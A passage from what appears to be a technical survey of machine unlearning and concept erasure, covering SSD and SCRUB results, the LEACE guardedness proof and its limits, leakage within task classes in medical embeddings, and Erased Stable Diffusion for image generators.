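Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet18 and on a Vision Transformer (ViT) with 85 million weights. A ViT splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The forget sets were whole classes, subclasses or 100 random images. For the subclass tests they used CIFAR-20, which has the same images as CIFAR-100 but groups its 100 classes under 20 broader labels. They could therefore try to make a model forget rockets but keep other vehicles with the same label.

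Foster and colleagues' membership score is the percentage of forgotten images that a simple classifier identifies as training data. The classifier uses the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. The score differs from the attack accuracy in the SCRUB experiments, where 50% meant guessing. Foster and colleagues take the retrained model's score as the target.

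| Forget set | Network | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: SSD | Membership: original | Membership: retrained | Membership: SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class "rocket" | ResNet18 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Class "rocket" | ViT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Class "lamp" | ViT | 0.0% | 36.9% | 95.6% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Subclass "sea" | ResNet18 | 91.5% | 75.4% | 90.8% | 52.1% | 21.8% |
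| Subclass "sea" | ViT | 95.1% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 66.0% | 82.2% |
| 100 random images | ResNet18 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 75.8% | 74.2% | 72.7% |
| 100 random images | ViT | 98.8% | 98.1% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 85.5% |

SSD did best at removing whole classes. Before unlearning, ResNet18 classified 80.9% of the CIFAR-100 rocket images correctly, and SSD reduced this to zero by changing only 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 76.3% to 74.5%, still above the retrained model's 72.8%. The membership score came close to the retrained model's.

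The same settings did not suit every class. When ResNet18 was made to forget "baby", its accuracy on the retained classes fell from 76.4% to 44.1%. Raising α from 10 to 20 brought it back to 73.0% and still removed the class. With "lamp", the ViT forgot too little and still recognised more than a third of the lamps after SSD. Its membership score was only 0.4%, so a low score does not show that a model has forgotten a class.

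For subclasses, the results depended heavily on the network. A retrained ResNet18 still gives most "sea" pictures the correct broad label because it was trained on similar scenes. On ResNet18, SSD lowered both accuracy and the membership score for "sea" well below the retrained model's values, so it removed more than retraining does. The excess was even larger for the "baby" subclass, where accuracy fell to 8.9%, compared with 80.0% after retraining. On the ViT, SSD removed too little of "sea", leaving a membership score of 82.2%, compared with 66.0% after retraining.

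The random images barely test forgetting, because so many similar pictures remain in the retain set that removing 100 images has little visible effect. Foster and colleagues report similar performance for SSD and retraining, but the untouched ResNet18 is just as close to the retrained model on membership score, at 1.6 points above it compared with 1.6 points below for SSD. On the ViT, the untouched model is closer than SSD, with a gap of 1.0 point compared with 6.2.

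In five experiments on photographs of celebrities, each removing one person's face, SSD reduced accuracy on the forgotten person from 97.8% to zero on average and left accuracy on the retained data almost unchanged at 98.4%.

The method's clearest advantage is speed. On the CIFAR-100 "rocket" task with ResNet18, SSD took 120 seconds and retraining took 1,805. Both times include loading the model and calculating the test scores, which took about 111 seconds without any unlearning, so they understate SSD's relative speed. In a separate timing test, computing the importances for the full training set took about 84% of SSD's running time. A model owner who had already stored them would save that time.

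### Versions that need no labels or tuning

Fisher importance depends on the loss, so it requires a correct label for every example. An owner may not have labels for, say, a catalogue of copyrighted images that might have been in the training data. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replace it with

Ωᵢ = (1/*N*) Σ |∂‖*f*(*x*)‖²/∂θᵢ|,

where *N* is the number of examples and ‖*f*(*x*)‖² is the sum of the squares of the model's outputs. This measures how strongly the outputs respond to a small change in the weight, whether or not they are correct. The rest of SSD stays the same.

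The label-free version performed about as well as the original. With the ViT, it removed the CIFAR-100 "lamp" subclass, which SSD had left partly intact. With ResNet18, it left an accuracy of 7.3% on the same subclass, compared with 0.0% for SSD and 23.0% for the retrained model, so it fell less far below the retrained model than SSD did.

Both versions need a suitable α. In the label-free tests on "rocket" with ResNet18, α = 1 reduced retain accuracy to 16.9%. Values from 5 to 25 removed the class and kept retain accuracy between 74.7% and 76.1%. At α = 50, the model still classified 71.9% of the rockets correctly. Schoepf and colleagues found that the useful range for ordinary SSD also changes with the task, from roughly 10–80 for the "rocket" class to 5–25 for the same images as a subclass.

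They therefore designed adaptive SSD, which fixes λ at 1 and calculates α. It ranks the weights by how specialised they are to the forget set and places the threshold at percentile

*p* = 100 − log(1 + 100*s*),

where *s* is again the forget set's share of the data. If the logarithm is natural, the method selects about 0.7% of the weights for a forget set of 1% and about 2.4% for one of 10%. The number grows slowly because Schoepf and colleagues assume that similar examples share weights. Since the threshold is a percentile, the method can always select something, even for a forget set too large for a fixed α.

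The adaptive version of SSD avoided the worst failures. ResNet18 forgot the "baby" class and kept a retain accuracy of 76.1%, and the ViT forgot "lamp" completely. But on some subclasses, the adaptive version pushed accuracy further below the retrained model's than ordinary SSD did. With ResNet18, accuracy on "sea" fell to 34.2%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary SSD and 91.5% after retraining. The ViT's accuracy on the "baby" subclass fell to 40.7%, although both ordinary SSD and retraining left it above 93%. The "sea" result is worse by the retraining standard, although Schoepf and colleagues describe it as stronger unlearning.

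Schoepf and colleagues built the adaptive version mainly to correct data-entry errors. Researchers have also tried SSD on deliberately poisoned data and developed a variant that is less sensitive to outliers.

### Speed and accuracy compared with SCRUB

Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on the same models in *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification Models*. These are their results for forgetting "rocket" from CIFAR-100, with the same kind of membership score.

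| Method | ResNet18: time | ResNet18: membership | ViT: time | ViT: membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5,840 s | 1.4% | 12,451 s | 1.2% |
| SSD | 214 s | 0.8% | 2,264 s | 3.0% |
| SCRUB | 528 s | 21.0% | 8,339 s | 30.0% |

SSD and SCRUB both reduced accuracy on the rockets to zero. SSD was about 2.5 times faster than SCRUB on ResNet18 and 3.7 times faster on the ViT, and its membership scores were much closer to the retrained model's. SCRUB kept slightly more accuracy on the retain set. On ResNet18 it kept 100.0% of the original model's accuracy, compared with 99.6% for SSD. On the ViT it improved on the original by 2.9%, probably because it continues to train on the retained images.

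These averages may hide damage to related classes. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* that a method can harm the retained examples most similar to the forget set without changing the average much. They propose measuring those examples separately. For instance, after a model forgets one subclass, the evaluator would check the other subclasses with the same broad label.

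Neither method did well when Safa and colleagues tried to make ResNet18 forget random portions of CIFAR-10, from 5% to 45% of the data. SSD's scores were identical to the original model's in every test. Safa and colleagues suggest that the Fisher importances of the two sets were too similar, as one would expect with a random sample. They also used α = 15, so by the formula SSD could not have selected any weights to dampen once the forget set reached 6.7% of the data.

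With 5% of the data to forget, SCRUB reduced accuracy on the retain set to 83% of its original value and raised accuracy on the forget set to 104% of its original value. The membership score reached 99%. These results are so contrary to SCRUB's objective that I suspect its settings were unsuitable. Safa and colleagues set α for SSD separately for each network, but used default values for SCRUB apart from doubling the number of epochs.

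They also tested SSD on MARBERT, an Arabic language model they had trained to predict hotel review ratings. SSD removed the three lowest ratings and preserved more accuracy on the retained data than the other methods did, but it failed to remove the two highest ratings, which made up most of the data. The limit on the size of the forget set may explain at least part of this failure.

### Why results from one trained model are not enough

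Many results in SSD's published tables have a standard deviation of zero because SSD has no random steps and should give the same answer each time it runs on the same model. The zeros don't show how SSD would perform on another model trained in the same way.

*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* sets out the problem mathematically. If researchers train *I* models and run the unlearning method *J* times on each, the variance of their average result is

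(1/*I*) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/*J*),

where σ²_train is the variance between trained models and σ²_unlearn is the variance between runs on the same model. For a deterministic method, σ²_unlearn is zero, so repeating the run adds no information. Only training more models reduces the uncertainty.

To measure the two variances, the researchers trained 75 ResNet18 models for each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every model. When SSD was used to forget a whole class, the variance in retain accuracy between trained models averaged 120, a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. On average, it would take 494 trained models to estimate retain accuracy with a 95% confidence interval two points wide, though the number varied greatly between classes. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) had already applied each unlearning method in its benchmark to ten separately trained models.

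The larger study also found an error in SSD's reference code. Fisher importance is the average of the squared gradients, but the code averages the gradients within each batch before squaring them. A batch with gradients of +2 and −2 therefore gets an importance of 0 instead of 4. The result also depends on how the code shuffles examples into batches, so the original implementation isn't fully deterministic. With this code, the limit of 1/α on the size of the forget set is only approximate.

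Correcting the error made SSD deterministic and reduced the variance in retain accuracy between trained models, from 120 to 93 for whole classes and from 22.7 to 0.6 for subclasses. But the variance in accuracy on the forgotten classes rose from 0.1 to 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. The researchers had kept the old value of α and say the corrected version needs tuning. The old code probably exaggerated how specialised some weights were, because gradients from images of one class tend to be similar and add up within a batch, while gradients in a mixed batch partly cancel. A threshold of 10 could then be too strict for the corrected importances, so that some models keep much of what they learned about the class.

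Later studies calculate importance in different ways. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) squares the gradient of each record separately and keeps α = 10 and λ = 1. *The Unseen Threat*, which looks for residual knowledge near forgotten inputs, describes SSD as comparing the forget set with the retain set, as Foster and colleagues did before they replaced the retain set with the full training data. Results reported for SSD may therefore come from rules that select different weights.

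## Erasing a concept from internal representations: what is proved and where the proof stops

SCRUB and SSD change a model's weights, while other methods edit its activations to remove a concept such as gender. One of these methods, LEACE, has a proof, which SCRUB and SSD lack, that a linear probe on the edited activations can predict the concept no better than a constant guess. The proof covers only linear probes, and only the data used to fit the edit.

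### Reading a concept with a linear probe

At each layer, a network represents its input as a vector *x*, a list of numbers called activations. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the vector has 768 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts one of two classes depending on whether the total is positive or negative. Researchers train the probe on activations from labelled examples, such as short biographies marked with the person's gender. If it then predicts gender correctly for new biographies, the activations contain information about gender that a single weighted sum can extract.

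Linear probes matter because networks seem to encode many concepts as directions in activation space. Earlier researchers trained networks to defeat a second network that predicted the concept, but in 2018 Elazar and Goldberg found that a newly trained classifier could often still recover the concept. According to *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025), many later researchers turned to blocking linear classifiers, which is more tractable than blocking arbitrary ones.

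### From INLP and RLACE to LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear probe for the concept and then projects the activations onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors on which its weighted sum is zero. This removes the component of the activations along the direction the probe used. INLP then trains a new probe on the result and repeats the process until no probe succeeds.

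Each round also removes anything else the lost dimensions encoded. Belrose and colleagues compared INLP with their own method, LEACE, in the paper *LEACE* by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds. Even then, a classifier applied to the INLP-edited activations could do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

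The experiment's conclusion depended on the erasure method. The researchers edited one layer of BERT at a time and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP removes so many dimensions that its effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

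RLACE, from 2022, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept and a projection to prevent that prediction by removing a limited number of dimensions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes this as an adversarial game. On BERT's activations for the biographies, RLACE brought gender prediction close to chance. LEACE reached chance by removing a single dimension, and was about 100 times faster because it calculates the edit from a formula.

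### Linear guardedness

Belrose and colleagues say that activations *X* *linearly guard* a concept *Z* if no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess:

min over *A*, *b* of E[loss(*AX* + *b*, *Z*)] = min over *b* of E[loss(*b*, *Z*)].

The equality must hold for every convex loss, such as cross-entropy. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the separate predictions' losses. A constant guess can use only the class frequencies. If 60% of the biographies are about men, the best constant guess under cross-entropy gives every biography a 60% probability of being about a man.

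The paper proves that these conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every component of the activations has zero covariance with every class label.

If every class has the same mean activation, a linear predictor does no better than a constant. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss of its average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, that average prediction equals its prediction for the class's mean activation. The classes share the same mean, so the average prediction is the same for all of them, and always predicting that value would give an equal or lower loss.

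For the converse, suppose the best constant guess is optimal under cross-entropy. No small change to the predictor's weights can then reduce the loss, so the gradient is zero. For the weights belonging to class *i*, the gradient at the constant guess is

P(*Z* = *i*) · (E[*X*] − E[*X* | *Z* = *i*]),

which is zero only if the mean activation of class *i* equals the overall mean. The covariance condition expresses the same difference. If *Zᵢ* is 1 for members of class *i* and 0 for everyone else, then Cov(*X*, *Zᵢ*) equals the expression above with its sign reversed.

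The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose nine in ten activations in class A equal 1 and the rest equal −9, while nine in ten in class B equal −1 and the rest equal 9. Both means are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of the examples correctly. A probe that minimizes cross-entropy would not find this threshold. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can still help rank examples when the class means are equal.

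### How LEACE finds the smallest edit

Consider edits of the form *Ax* + *b*. Let Σ_XZ be the matrix of covariances between the activations and the class labels. After the edit, the covariances are *A*Σ_XZ, so the edited activations guard the concept exactly when this product is zero. Many matrices satisfy that condition, including the zero matrix, which wipes out everything. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", uses the edit with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

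LEACE(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the mean activation and *W* is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. LEACE subtracts the mean from an activation and multiplies by *W*, so that every direction has variance one and different directions are uncorrelated. *P* then picks out the part that lies along directions correlated with the concept. *W*⁺ reverses the whitening of that part, and LEACE subtracts it from the original activation.

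Whitening matters because the components of real activations are correlated, so setting one to zero discards information that the others could have partly restored. In whitened coordinates, the remaining directions contain no linear information about the erased ones, so the orthogonal projection is the smallest edit.

Take an activation with two components. Let *x*₂ have mean zero and variance one, and be independent of a balanced label *Z* that is 0 or 1. Let

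*x*₁ = *x*₂ + 2(*Z* − ½),

so that *x*₁ is one more than *x*₂ in one class and one less in the other. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which differ only along the first axis. Deleting that axis gives (0, *x*₂) and erases the label, but the mean squared change is the variance of *x*₁, which is 2.

LEACE uses the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂. The activations' covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and their covariance with *Z* is (½, 0), so the formula subtracts *x*₁ − *x*₂ from the first component and leaves the second unchanged, giving (*x*₂, *x*₂). Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always 1 or −1, the mean squared change is only 1. The total variance falls from 3 to 2, whereas deleting the axis reduces it to 1.

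Both edits preserve only *x*₂, so a linear classifier trained afterwards could do equally well with either. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections erase the same directions, linear classifiers refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) make identical predictions. The smaller edit helps when later layers stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model, because those layers were trained on the original activations.

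If the label of every example is available when the edit runs, *oracle LEACE* can make an even smaller change:

*X*′ = *X* − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (*Z* − E[*Z*]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the labels. With two classes, this simply shifts each class so that its mean matches the overall mean. In the example above it also gives (*x*₂, *x*₂), because *x*₁ − *x*₂ reveals the label exactly. When the activations reveal the label less reliably, ordinary LEACE has to change them more than the oracle does.

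### Concept scrubbing in language models

Erasing a concept from one layer does not keep it out of the next. The blocks of a language model are nonlinear, so they can turn information that no linear probe could read into a form that a linear probe can read. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer. Editing one layer also changes activations in all later layers, so edits fitted separately to the original model might miss part of the concept. Concept scrubbing fits the edits in order, passing each layer's edited activations through the next block before calculating the next edit.

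In 2023, Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four models in EleutherAI's Pythia series. They labelled the words with an automatic tagging program, fitted the edits on about 4 million tokens (words or word fragments) and measured the loss on another 4 million. As a control, they removed the same number of dimensions at random. They also tried spectral attribute removal (SAL), which can also guarantee linear guardedness but doesn't adjust for correlations between components.

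The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The frequency baseline predicts each token from how common it is and ignores the context.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random dimensions | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
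| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Frequency baseline | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE multiplied every model's loss by at least 2.5, while removing random dimensions barely changed it. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, so an experiment with SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance.

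However, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the frequency baseline after LEACE. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should still beat that baseline, so I suspect the edits damaged other abilities too. In early trials, LEACE also made the activations of some models grow out of control at certain layers. The researchers fixed this by blending LEACE's projection with SAL's wherever LEACE's alone increased the total variance. They tested only one very broad concept and call for experiments on narrower ones.

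Editing the activations leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch off the edits gets the original model back. The proof covers what a linear probe can read from the edited activations, not what the weights contain. Some methods for image generators use similar closed-form calculations to edit the weights themselves.

### Equal means with different spreads

The guarantee also does not cover nonlinear probes. Suppose activations are equally likely to be 1 or −1 in class A, and 3 or −3 in class B. Both classes have mean zero, so the label is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But a probe that squares each activation gets 1 for class A and 9 for class B, so it separates the classes perfectly.

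Real activations also hold information of this kind. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings, the activations a model produces to summarize its input, from four vision models. The images came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the attribute higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

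Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new photographs their average scores rose to between 0.538 and 0.554, because means that are equal in one sample are only roughly equal in another. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903 on the same edited embeddings.

Some researchers have built nonlinear erasers using kernels, functions that compare activations in a way equivalent to adding nonlinear features such as squares and products. But an eraser fitted with one kernel protects poorly against probes that use another. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information is intractable unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form.

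### How much information perfect erasure can keep

Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues set aside the difficulty of finding an edit in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) and ask how much information the best possible one could preserve. Let *Y* be the edited activations. Erasure is perfect if *Y* is statistically independent of the concept, so that no probe of any kind can detect it. In that case,

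I(*Y*; *X*) ≤ H(*X* | *Z*).

The left side is the mutual information between the edited and original activations, the number of bits that one gives about the other. The right side is the uncertainty about the original activation that remains for someone who knows the concept. Since the edit uses only *X*, I(*Y*; *X*) = I(*Y*; *Z*) + I(*Y*; *X* | *Z*). Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second cannot exceed H(*X* | *Z*), which proves the result.

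Suppose the concept to erase is a class, and there are four equally likely activations, with *a* and *b* in one class and *c* and *d* in the other. Each activation carries two bits of information, one of which is the class. An edit that maps *a* and *c* to one value, and *b* and *d* to another, hides the class and keeps the other bit, which is the most that any edit hiding the class can keep. An edit that keeps more than one bit must reveal at least as much about the class as it keeps beyond that bit.

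The example reaches the limit because the probabilities in the two classes match. If *a* and *b* were equally likely but *c* occurred nine times as often as *d*, the frequencies after a one-to-one matching would still reveal some information about the class. The edit would then have to assign some values at random, which would lose more information. Chowdhury and colleagues approximate the best random assignment because finding it exactly is computationally hard. They also assume a finite set of possible activations and no overlap between classes.

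In tests on artificial data, INLP and LEACE preserved much of the information but leaked the concept, while two earlier nonlinear methods removed the concept along with much of the other information. The new edits reached the limit when the classes had matching distributions. For real embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the distributions from samples, but the new edits still leaked less than the other methods did about gender in word embeddings and about religion in embeddings of online comments.

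I am cautious about treating the number of bits as a measure of usefulness. Matching *a* with *d* and *b* with *c* would satisfy the limit just as well. In real data, an arbitrary matching could give a male nurse and a female engineer the same edited vector, which preserves the bits in a form that a profession classifier could not use.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train a network to find a suitable edit. An encoder turns each activation *X* into *Y*, and a decoder reconstructs *X* from *Y* and the concept label *Z*. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and a measure of the dependence between *Y* and the concept. If both reach zero, *Y* is independent of the concept and keeps H(*X* | *Z*) bits, the maximum. But training isn't guaranteed to reach zero, so the evidence for any particular trained model still comes from the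 probes people have tried on it. The theorem also assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept.

### Leakage within a task class

That assumption fails for professions and gender, for example. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for the biographies, the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between its recognition rates for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, even though no linear probe could predict gender from those activations overall.

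He and colleagues explain how this can happen. In their main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. The two are strongly associated. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one.

Suppose a linear score averages 1 for patients with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not they have a tube. Its average is then 0.88 among patients with tubes and 0.11 among those without. Linear guardedness requires these averages to be equal, so LEACE rules out such a score. In general, if a score's average depends only on the diagnosis, its averages for the two tube groups differ by

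(0.88 − 0.11) · (*g*₁ − *g*₀),

where *g*₁ and *g*₀ are its averages with and without a pneumothorax. Guardedness forces this product to zero, and with it the score's linear information about the diagnosis. If the edited embeddings still support a linear diagnosis, they must therefore differ on average between patients with and without tubes *who have the same diagnosis*. He and colleagues call this conditional leakage.

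They tested the argument on 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The table shows AUROC on images not used for fitting, including for TC-LEACE, their modified version of LEACE. The stronger attack is either a linear probe or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

| Task | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect tubes within a diagnosis, stronger attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
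| Detect tubes within a diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detect pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE left substantial leakage and made linear diagnosis much worse. Two common checks would not have revealed the leakage. A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the proof guarantees. An attack that did not use the diagnosis scored 0.804 on new images, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

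Part of the remaining linear signal arises because LEACE was fitted and tested on different samples. To remove that effect, the researchers also fitted LEACE on the embeddings being released. A linear probe still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups, so the conflict is real, though its linear part is small here.

### What SPLINCE and distributional methods offer

If an employer uses LEACE to erase gender from the activations of a program that screens job applications, the erasure may also remove information about professions associated with gender. To protect the task, SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues called SPLICE in an early version of their paper, adds to LEACE's condition the requirement that the covariance between the activations and the task label stay exactly the same. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes the activations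 least.

For a binary attribute, SPLINCE and LEACE erase the same direction. By the theorem on refitted classifiers, SPLINCE can then outperform LEACE only if the classifier stays fixed or is retrained with regularisation. On the X-rays, the two methods' results with refitted linear probes differed by at most 0.009. SPLINCE also has the same conflict, because it preserves the linear signal about the diagnosis by design and so must leave a difference between patients with and without tubes in at least one diagnosis group.

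Distributional methods aim to give every class the same distribution of activations, removing differences in spread as well as in means. For example, Saillenfest and Lemberger's LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), learns an orthogonal projection under which the class distributions match. If such a method succeeded completely, no one could learn anything about the concept from the edited embeddings alone.

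But He and colleagues prove that it would still leak the concept within task classes whenever the task and the concept are associated and the embeddings keep any information about the task. Leakage is possible even without an association. Suppose the diagnosis and the tube are independent coin tosses and the embedding records only whether they match. The embedding alone reveals nothing about the tube, but anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work it out.

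Using the true labels can make the problem worse. He and colleagues tested an existing defence for medical embeddings that fits a regression on the sensitive attribute and subtracts the fitted part. For a single attribute, this is the same calculation as oracle LEACE. The defence raised the neural network's AUROC for tubes within a diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142 above its score on the original embeddings. It subtracts a different vector depending on whether the patient has a tube, so the edit itself can add the information that the hospital wants to hide to the embeddings.

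TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) removes the mean difference between patients with and without tubes within each diagnosis group, but gives up overall guardedness. It recovered 76% of the accuracy that the linear diagnosis lost under LEACE, with about the same leakage within groups. However, an attack without the diagnosis became more successful, at 0.857 compared with 0.804. The evidence for the method comes mainly from this one strongly associated pair. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them weakly associated, the improvement in accuracy over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

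## How concepts are removed from image generators and language models

Anyone who has a model's weights can switch off LEACE, so a developer who wants to publish the weights has to remove the concept by changing them. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) do this for image generators. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) do it for language models.

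### Working without a list of training examples

SCRUB and SSD start from a forget set, but nobody can list every picture from which an image generator learned what nudity looks like. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced ESD, which needs only the concept's name, in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They say that a model may have learned a concept like nudity from a large and unknown part of its training data. Similarly, it could have learned Van Gogh's style from photographs of his paintings, but also from posters and imitations whose captions never mention him.

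Language-model methods usually need sample documents, but these represent a whole field of knowledge and need not come from the training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RMU, assumes that the method cannot see the test questions. The method is meant to remove all hazardous knowledge of a certain kind after seeing only a limited sample.

Without a list of examples, there is no clear retain set on which to train a reference model, and filtering the data automatically does not reliably remove the concept. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with public weights, filtered explicit images from the training data for version 2.0 and used 150,000 GPU-hours to train it. Gandikota and colleagues gave several versions 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and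 417 from version 2.0. ESD reduced the number for version 1.4 to 134. If version 2.0 were the reference, ESD would have removed too much, even though a developer who wants no nudity at all would prefer ESD's result.

For language models, researchers usually try to lower the model's score on a multiple-choice test to the level of random guessing. A model retrained without the dangerous documents would probably score higher, because it could work out some answers from ordinary biology.

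### How a prompt guides a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over a series of steps, often 50. During training, the developers add known amounts of noise to captioned images, and the network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image, the caption and the step number. To generate a picture, the network predicts the noise in the current image, the program removes part of it, and the process repeats. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.) To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the program asks for two predictions at each step, one with the prompt *c* and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them:

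guided prediction = ε(*x*ₜ, *t*) + α[ε(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ε(*x*ₜ, *t*)].

Here *x*ₜ is the noisy image at step *t*, ε is the predicted noise, and α is a number above one, such as 7.5. The expression in square brackets is the guidance direction, which is the change the prompt makes to the predicted noise.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

ESD reverses the guidance direction for the unwanted concept. It freezes the original network, whose predictions are written ε* below, and trains a copy so that its prediction for the concept's name matches

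ε*(*x*ₜ, *t*) − η[ε*(*x*ₜ, *c*, *t*) − ε*(*x*ₜ, *t*)],

where η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that one component of the predicted noise is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". The guidance direction is then 0.3, and with η = 1 the copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 when someone asks for Van Gogh. If the prediction for an empty prompt stays the same, ordinary guidance with α = 7.5 magnifies the reversal, and the guided prediction becomes 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05.

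Gandikota and colleagues derive this target from the distribution of images they want. The new probability of an image *x* should be proportional to

P(*x*) / P(*c* | *x*)^η,

where P(*x*) is its probability under the original model and P(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the image shows the concept. By Bayes' rule, P(*c* | *x*) is proportional to P(*x* | *c*)/P(*x*). Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives

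∇log P(*x*) − η[∇log P(*x* | *c*) − ∇log P(*x*)].

The noise that a diffusion model predicts is an estimate of such a gradient, apart from its sign and a factor that depends on the step. Replacing each gradient with the matching noise prediction gives ESD's target.

ESD needs no existing pictures for training. The copy generates partly denoised images from the concept's name, and the frozen network makes two predictions for each image, one with the name and one without. ESD combines these predictions into a target and trains the copy to reduce the squared difference between its own prediction and that target. Gandikota and colleagues made 1,000 updates, each on one image.

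The effect depends on which weights the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the image, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers of the denoising network, so it affects images whatever the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh, it also removed elements of his style from pictures in the style of other artists. They recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Later descriptions sometimes differ, as when *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as training all the parameters.

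To test the removal of artistic styles, Gandikota and colleagues asked 13 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. Real works by the artist scored 3.85 on average, and the original model's imitations scored 3.21. Pictures from the model edited with ESD-x scored 1.12. Pictures made with two methods that steer the model away from a style during generation, without changing its weights, scored 2.00 and 2.22.

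Stronger erasure of nudity caused more damage to unrelated images. The last column shows how much less often a classifier recognised ordinary objects in the edited model's pictures.

| Strength η | Reduction in nudity | Reduction in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

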